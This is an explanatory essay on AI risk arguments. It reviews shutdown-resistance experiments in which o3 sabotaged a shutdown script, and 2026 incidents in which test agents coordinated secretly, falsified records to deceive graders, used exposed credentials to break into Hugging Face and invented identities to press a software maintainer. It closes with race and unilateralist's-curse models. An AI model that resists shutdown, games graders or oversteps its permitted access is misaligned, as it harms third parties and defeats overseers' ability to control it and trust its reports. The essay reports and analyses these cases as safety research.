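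Another critic argues that an AI system needs coherence to complete long tasks, even if minds don't need it in general. To complete a project that takes weeks, a system must keep thousands of actions directed at the same result, and AI companies are trying to build systems that can. A sceptic replied that this makes only a particular run of the system coherent, and that the underlying model may still pursue unrelated goals in different runs. Such inconsistency would make it harder for a model to follow a secret plan across many conversations, but would give much less protection against a single long run with access to money and computers.

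### Whether models use their abilities for the task

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given. They measured a model's abilities in small subtasks, worked out how well a model with those abilities could do on the whole task, and compared that with how well it actually did.

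The tasks involved gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan in a simple world of blocks. Suppose a model can estimate a block's height accurately by measuring it several times, and can pick the tallest combination from a list of heights. If it measures each block only once when asked to build the tallest tower, and builds a shorter one than it could have, it isn't fully using its abilities.

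Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. Each model's goal-directedness score was fairly similar across tasks and was distinct from its overall performance. Encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested also performed below their ability until they were urged to make an effort. Judges saw an improvement in 77 per cent of comparisons, but this win rate does not measure how large the improvement was.

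This measure is closer to what the power-seeking argument requires than a fitted utility function is, because it concerns what a model does to reach a result. But the user sets the goal, which ends with the task. One observer pointed out that models don't seem to look for more tasks or try to persuade people to assign them more, as they might if their goal were to complete tasks in general. A researcher who had tested o3 and an earlier Claude model disagreed, arguing that those models' behaviour made sense only if they also cared about something beyond the immediate task.

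### Resistance to shutdown

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. They added that this did not show that current models actively resist such changes. Models' answers about shutdown can be unstable. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

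In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would resist being shut down. It gave them a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that their computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. They could find and change the shutdown script. o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instructions about shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt told it to allow itself to be shut down.

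In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation for the sabotage. The prompt told the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which took priority. When they stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown did, the sabotage disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini.

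A later paper from Palisade, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), tested more models and more versions of the prompt. Some models still sabotaged the shutdown when told not to interfere, in up to 97 per cent of runs. The rate depended on how clear and emphatic the instruction was, and on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

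Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is good evidence that the models they tested did not value staying switched on above everything else. It doesn't show that clear instructions are enough to prevent resistance in every model, or that the rate of resistance is exactly zero. Even if a model never resists in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent.

The two explanations also overlap more than they appear to. According to the power-seeking argument, even an agent that doesn't value its own existence resists shutdown, because it can't finish its task once it is off. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish some maths problems fits that description, whether or not the instructions were ambiguous. With the clarified prompt, these models gave more weight to an explicit order than to finishing the task, at least when the task was a few maths problems.

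Threatening a model with shutdown when it has nothing left to do could test whether it wants to survive for its own sake. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a related test, in which they removed the conflict between the instructions to finish the tasks and to allow shutdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. The sabotage in Palisade's tests did not depend on a stable ranking of outcomes. The models' willingness to be switched off changed with the wording and position of a sentence in the prompt, but they could still find the shutdown script and disable it.

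## What AI agents did outside their instructions in 2026

In Palisade's tests, models disabled a shutdown script that the testers had put within their reach. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, though nobody had planned to give them the opportunity.

An incident like this shows what agents will do outside a staged scenario, but its causes are harder to establish because it isn't a controlled experiment. Four questions help relate such incidents to the risk arguments. Did the agents have a persistent aim? Did they seek access or resources to achieve it? Does their behaviour fit one consistent utility function? Would something simpler, such as a badly configured test or an overzealous effort to finish the task, explain the behaviour equally well?

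### The Hugging Face incident

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of the incident was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

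*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared internal service, and asked them for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

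Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the specified flaw. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and believed that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to deceive this grader. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading. OpenAI had not set up a transcript check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

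The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking there for records showing how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents were taking part. They reached private databases and code. Early on 12 July many of the runs stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

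In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how it was scored. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60 of them, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

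These figures are uncertain because the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify most of them, and they had no time to check its classifications in detail. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, which may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was.

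Over 90 per cent of the agents already active on the board joined the attack. But if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent of them ever used the board, and the investigators did not study the rest. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one model, so the 700 agents are closer to one case of a model behaving badly than to 700 separate cases.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions they would cover, chose which data to share, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. One reader of the forum version of *Brief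 independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

### Aims, means and sacrifices

The agents persisted for days in trying to get a passing score, switching methods when one failed. An agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then directed hundreds of others. The newer agent treated Hugging Face's servers as a possible route to the benchmark's own systems. It seems to have dropped this route when other agents found no connection, which suggests that breaking into Hugging Face was only a means to a passing score.

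Agents also sought access before they knew how they would use it. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help, but expected to find something useful. This is close to what Bostrom predicted. It also shows that an agent doesn't need a lifelong ambition to seek such access, since these agents sought it for a test that lasted a few days.

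A single utility function is much harder to find in the record. One agent considered a way of tampering with the grading, but gave up the idea after estimating that it would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its own attempt in more than 20 per cent. A maximiser that cared about its own score might reason in this way. But other agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that the rest could learn from the results. One of them was reluctant to lose its very large remaining budget, but went ahead after reasoning that its own utility was perhaps "already near zero".

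Some agents set up messages that would reach the other agents only after their own runs had ended. They took a risk for a benefit that came after their assigned task was over, which is a sign of an aim wider than the task. But the benefit went to agents taking the same test in the same week, so it isn't evidence of plans that extend far into the future.

The agents' moral limits were also inconsistent. One agent refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and consulted the board first. When a third objected that this would be social engineering, that agent dropped the idea, although it would have sent the email from a computer the agents had hacked. A utility function over whole histories could fit all this behaviour but would not have helped anyone predict it.

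These inconsistencies did not prevent large-scale cooperation. Agents assigned work to each other, took over abandoned projects and respected some vetoes. In this they resembled the group of limited systems that some critics consider a better model than a single maximiser. The 11 agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early 12 July, and the attack then faded. The group may have depended on these leaders, but many ordinary members stopped at the same time, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue.

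Agents going too far to complete their tasks explains much of this behaviour, especially as many of the tasks were impossible. It doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. One researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. A habit of helping other agents could have carried over here, but the investigators could not examine the training.

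The agents showed more interest in deceiving the grader than in deceiving people. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records, although all the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents were reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. Only three to six agents considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

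### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

A few weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges in simulated networks. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off the cyber classifiers that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

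In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. Most of these actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent examples.

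Here too, the agents persistently pursued their task and acquired accounts and false identities to help complete it. But none of them tried to break out of AISI's secure test environment. This counts against a general drive to escape, though agents that already had internet access had less need to escape.

A faulty test explains part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems out of scope, but did not tell the agents how they could use the internet. However, AISI found that some agents went beyond the limits even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), also says it is unclear how far the agents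 understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI was investigating its own mistakes and planned to have METR review the case independently.

In September, AISI reported on a simulation that could test some of these explanations without endangering anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. The cyber classifiers were off again. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation.

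Astra broke the limits more often than the two older models, but it also often asked for permission before it attacked, which they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. It would be odd for an agent that cared only about the result to ask, unless it expected permission to be useful. The behaviour fits more easily with a model that has learned several habits, some of which conflict.

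The high rate partly reflects how the test began. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have made the permitted methods look hopeless. AISI considers the test's main limitation to be that Astra may have recognised the simulation. OpenAI reports in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or circumventing controls. Both results could be right, since a model may behave better in ordinary work than in difficult hacking tasks. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has shown that newer models break limits more often in general.

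A later AISI test, published in December, measured only the models' ability to carry out an attack they were assigned. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had turned off internet access for the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no security team to respond, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result shows how much damage such a model might do if it exceeded its instructions, but not how likely it is to do so.

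The table compares the three cases in which agents did exceed their instructions.

| Question | Hugging Face, July | AISI's live tests, July | AISI's simulation, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent aim? | Yes, to pass the test, and for some agents to help others pass | Yes, to solve the challenge | Within some runs; the test did not look for lasting aims |
| Access or resources as a means? | Yes, credentials, servers and internet access | Yes, accounts and false identities | Yes, false identities and other people's software |
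| One consistent utility function? | Poor fit | Too little evidence | Too little evidence |
| Would a simpler account do? | For much of it, but not the sacrifices | In the runs with a faulty prompt, but not all | Partly, but clearer limits did not end the attacks |

### Outcome-seeking agents or badly run tests?

People who expect training on outcomes to produce agents that seek outcomes can cite these cases as confirmation, as one commenter on Shah's post did. Cotra, writing in her own name in Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face incident "a major warning shot". The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Models from more than one developer behaved this way, and AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat.

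Others can read the same cases as failures of containment and specification. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Such failures may be nearly enough to explain some cases. For example, when Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's tests, a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct that AISI found "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

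Weak containment allowed the agents to attack Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why they tried. Honest work failed because the tasks were impossible, but an agent could have reported this. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

A commenter on Cotra's article suggested that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explanation is simpler than one involving secret, lasting goals, and it fits the evidence better. But it is compatible with the power-seeking argument, in which access and evasion are also means to an end. The incidents support that argument's prediction for agents with difficult tasks, long budgets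 and reduced safeguards. They give little evidence about what goals such agents would have after the task.

To settle more of this, investigators would need to study how the models were trained. METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI covered neither question.

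## Models of competition and of the unilateralist's curse

OpenAI chose to run tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, and its rivals face similar choices as their systems become more capable. According to the competition argument, developers may end up with dangerous systems that none of them wanted. People who make this argument often run together three mechanisms:

- Selection among AI systems: buyers and developers copy some systems more than others, so the traits of the successful ones spread, whether or not anybody likes those traits.
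- Races between developers: each developer would prefer to be careful, but neglects safety because a rival might finish first.
- The unilateralist's curse: each developer wants what is best for everyone, but whichever one most underestimates the danger goes ahead.

Races and the unilateralist's curse have different causes. Developers race because they care who wins, and if they stopped caring, the race would end but the curse would remain. The curse arises because they can't all measure the danger exactly, and they might still race even if they could.

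### Selection among AI systems

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI systems and tend to make them selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, explain that he relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from each other.
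2. Heredity: new members resemble the ones they came from.
3. Differential fitness: some variants leave more copies than others.

AI systems meet all three. Companies offer different models, build new ones out of old ones, and withdraw those that nobody uses.

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, an agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will sometimes do better. And a company making cuts is more likely to keep a system it depends on for its daily work than one it can easily do without.

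Suppose 1 per cent of delivery firms use an AI dispatcher that falsifies drivers' hours, and that their numbers grow 10 per cent faster each month than those of honest firms. After about four years they will make up half the industry. This can happen even if nobody plans it and the dispatcher has no goals.

The argument also assumes that competition is strong enough to outweigh what designers intend, and that selection usually favours selfishness. The first is more likely if there are many varied systems that change quickly. On the second, altruism evolves among animals under special conditions, such as when it helps relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will hold between humans and far more capable AI systems.

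This argument does not require an expected-utility maximiser. Even Grace's house-tidying machine, which consists entirely of reflexes, could spread if it were cheap to buy and hard to remove. The argument is also separate from the power-seeking argument, because selection could favour systems that gain influence even if none of them worked out that influence was useful.

### Natural selection or dog breeding?

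Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and dogs that attack people are killed or kept from breeding. Hendrycks's conclusion holds for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits. But people choose which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes.

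Competition between companies doesn't necessarily make products more dangerous either. Boudry and Friederich's main example is aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers wanted safe flights and regulators demanded them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy.

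Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. AI also has many more uses than a nuclear reactor, and so more ways to go wrong, and its designers understand it less well. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power, which they call "going feral".

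Their reply is convincing when the people doing the selecting can see the bad trait and have a reason to remove it, as breeders do when a dog bites. But the lax grader in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles could not distinguish a real rule from a bare list, so training reinforced a shortcut nobody wanted. The aviation example also depends on customers suffering from the product's failures, whereas an AI system that enriches its owner at other people's expense may keep all its customers.

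Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an agent might understand how people select AI systems and hide its selfishness. They reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so hiding its selfishness can't explain how it became selfish. This is a good answer to stories about deliberate deception, but the models in the train puzzles didn't need to be selfish to learn a shortcut that the grader missed.

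The two sides disagree about how much the people who select AI systems can foresee, and what they have reason to select for. Neither needs to assume that the systems have utility functions.

### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple model of a race between developers:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ.
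2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI.
4. The AI succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's level of safety. Otherwise there is a disaster.

The losers' precautions therefore make no difference to the outcome. If μ is small, the teams have nearly equal capabilities and even a slight cut in safety can decide the race, but capability matters more as μ increases.

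A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

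Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se for each extra win. Its expected gain is ε × se/μ.
- Its AI is more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway. The expected loss is ε/n.

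The two are equal when s = μ/(en). If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. For example, five teams with μ = 2 and e = 1 choose a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take fewer risks than weaker ones. A team with capability c chooses a safety level s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

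If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to keep its safety low enough that the second-best team won't try to overtake it. Let Δ be the difference between their capabilities and s the leader's safety. To win, the second team would have to reduce its safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, so the winner is less safe when the race is closer.

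The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, worked out from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, information about how capable the teams are also adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to neglect safety.

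The results for information and the number of teams have exceptions. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, but 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. If each team knows only its own capability, μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

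In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers knew almost nothing about capabilities. Developers knew what resources they had, but not how hard it would be to build AI. They now publish benchmark scores, which give each developer a rough idea of how it compares with the others.

The model assumes that the teams maximise expected utility, but not that the AI does. It also assumes that a carelessly built AI might cause a disaster, which needs support from another argument, such as the power-seeking or flawed-measure argument. The teams could also be imperfect maximisers, since Armstrong and colleagues suggest that they might reach the equilibrium gradually, as each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others.

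### Changing the model's assumptions

The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. But some safety work also makes a product better, as it did in aviation. If each unit of safety reduced a team's score by only half a unit, the five teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ = 2 and e = 1, would choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues recommend steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

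The model also assumes that the teams know how dangerous their choices are. Suppose the same five teams, with the original cost of safety, all believe that a disaster is half as likely as it is. At every level of safety, the gain from cutting back now exceeds the loss the teams expect, so they take no precautions. Disaster is then certain, but each team puts its probability at 50 per cent.

Finally, each team in the model makes only one decision. Developers that deal with each other for years can make their restraint depend on what the others do. If they can check each other's precautions, this might keep them safer than the model predicts.

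### The most optimistic developer decides

Misjudgements can do harm even without a race. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to show how one person's misjudgement can affect everyone.

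In their model, n people can each carry out a project alone. The project has the same value V for the common good whoever does it, and everyone wants to go ahead only if V is positive. Nobody knows V. Each person has an estimate, which is V plus a random error, and the errors are independent. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)ⁿ.

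Suppose an AI system would have a value of −1, and developers' errors in estimating that value are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer builds the system if its estimate is positive, which requires an error above 1. Each developer has a 15.9 per cent chance of making an error this large, but the system gets built if even one of them makes it.

| Developers able to build it | Chance that at least one does |
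|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

None of the developers is selfish, and their estimates are right on average, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) starts from the same comparison in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*.

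Developers can compensate by requiring a higher estimate before they build. If each of the five builds only when its estimate is above about 0.83, each has a 3.4 per cent chance of building the harmful system, and the chance that at least one builds it returns to 16 per cent. The higher threshold rarely blocks a clearly good system. If the system's value is +1, at least one of the five will still build it 98.5 per cent of the time.

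The best threshold depends on how good such projects usually are. In an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, choose the threshold T that maximises the average of

V × (1 − F(T − V)ⁿ)

over all the values that a project might have. If those values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

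### When developers make the same mistakes

AI developers hire each other's staff, read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The next table keeps the system's value at −1 and varies the correlation between the errors of five developers. In the last column, they average their estimates and build the system only if the average is positive.

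| Correlation between errors | At least one builds alone | They build after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 15% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse because extra developers add fewer independent chances of a serious mistake. At a correlation of 1, the five always agree and are no more likely to build the system than one developer alone. But averaging their estimates also helps less, because it can't correct an error they all share. If they all rely on the same flawed safety test, they should look for different evidence before they compare estimates.

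### Developers who allow for the curse

The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* points out that Bostrom and colleagues' result applies to people who act naively on their own estimates. In its example, several scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Each has an impression of whether publishing would be good or bad, which is right with probability p. One scientist's choice matters only if none of the others publishes. If the others all follow their impressions, their silence means that they all think publication is a bad idea.

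Suppose there are five scientists, p is 75 per cent, and publication is as likely to be good as bad before anyone forms an impression. If one scientist has a good impression and the other four have bad ones, the chance that publication is good is only 1/(1 + 3³), or 3.6 per cent, so the scientist with the good impression should stay silent. But if all five reasoned this way, they would always stay silent. Nobody could then learn anything from their silence, and a scientist with a good impression should publish.

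In equilibrium, with 15 scientists, each one who has a good impression of the paper publishes it at random, about 15 per cent of the time. As a group, they publish a harmful paper 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if they naively follow their impressions. They also fail to publish a good paper 18 per cent of the time. On average they are wrong 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than letting one of them decide alone. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

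So the curse is strongest when the people who decide are not ideal expected-utility maximisers. To avoid it, people need to consider what they can infer from others' restraint, and experiments suggest that many don't. In a game that Samuelson and Bazerman introduced in 1985, a buyer bids for a company without knowing its value. The seller knows what the company is worth to them and accepts only bids of at least that amount. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses a 1994 version by Holt and Sherman, in which the company was worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller.

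| Range of values to the seller | Best bid | Bid if the buyer ignores what acceptance reveals | What participants bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | Even more than 3.56 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | Even less than 0.81 |

Sellers of the more valuable companies reject low bids, so a buyer should expect a company whose owner accepts to be worth less than average. A buyer who ignores this bids too much in the first design. In the second, the same mistake leads the buyer to bid too little, because they overlook that a higher bid attracts better companies. In a third design, where the mistake should make no difference, participants bid close to the best amount.

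*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites two more encouraging studies. In an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, individual jurors did respond to the strategic effects of a unanimity rule, although theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. In a study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues, companies avoided the winner's curse impressively well.

AI companies have as much money at stake as those bidders, but a bidder soon finds out whether it paid too much and can be more careful next time. A developer may get no second chance after a catastrophe. It also can't always tell whether its rivals are holding back because they think a system is too dangerous or because they can't build it.

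### When one actor can block something good

The curse also applies when any one party can block a beneficial action. Suppose five developers consider a safety agreement with a value of +1 that takes effect only if they all sign it. Each refuses if it estimates the value to be negative. The chance that at least one refuses is 58 per cent, the same as the chance that at least one builds the harmful system. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, though they acknowledge that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than a different view of the common good.

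A rule that requires unanimity therefore replaces one problem with another. The table compares several rules for five developers with independent errors.

| Rule | They build a system worth −1 | They build a system worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can build | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any one can build if its estimate exceeds 0.83 | 16% | 98.5% |
| One named developer decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
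| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Unanimity might still be the best rule if a harmful system could kill everyone and a good one could be delayed. The reasoning is reversed for decisions about safety agreements, because delay makes them fail.

Sauermann (2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups decided how much to contribute to a public good. Groups that used majority rule contributed about as much as individuals did, while those that needed unanimity contributed significantly less. This suggests that unanimity can hold back cooperation, but because contributing has a private cost, the low contributions may reflect self-interest as well as different views of what was best for everyone.

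### Has acting alone usually done harm?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may count against them, because many people who now seem to have made important progress acted against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was by leaking the Pentagon Papers, which most people with access to them presumably thought should stay secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend people who act alone.

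Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that, in the past, strong pressure to obey authority may have made people act alone too rarely, so the curse partly corrected another bias. They think this pressure is now weak in science, which gives prizes for originality and being first.

The historical record is also a better guide to survivable mistakes than to fatal ones. If a maverick's idea fails, others usually learn from it and carry on. A long series of such experiments can do good overall even if most fail, but not if one failure could end the series.

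### Why the remedies differ

Slowing a race requires changing what the teams gain by winning or by neglecting safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, all of which would reduce enmity. Teams that trust each other enough could also agree to be safer than they would be in equilibrium. None of this removes the unilateralist's curse, because five developers without enmity would still build the harmful system 58 per cent of the time if each relied on its own estimate.

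The curse calls for better collective judgement. Bostrom and colleagues propose three ways to achieve it:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.
- Each can adjust their estimate to allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic.
- Each can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, for example by following existing laws, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would turn out.

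Their example of a group decision is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which American microbiologists agreed to in mid-1974. It held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing the research.

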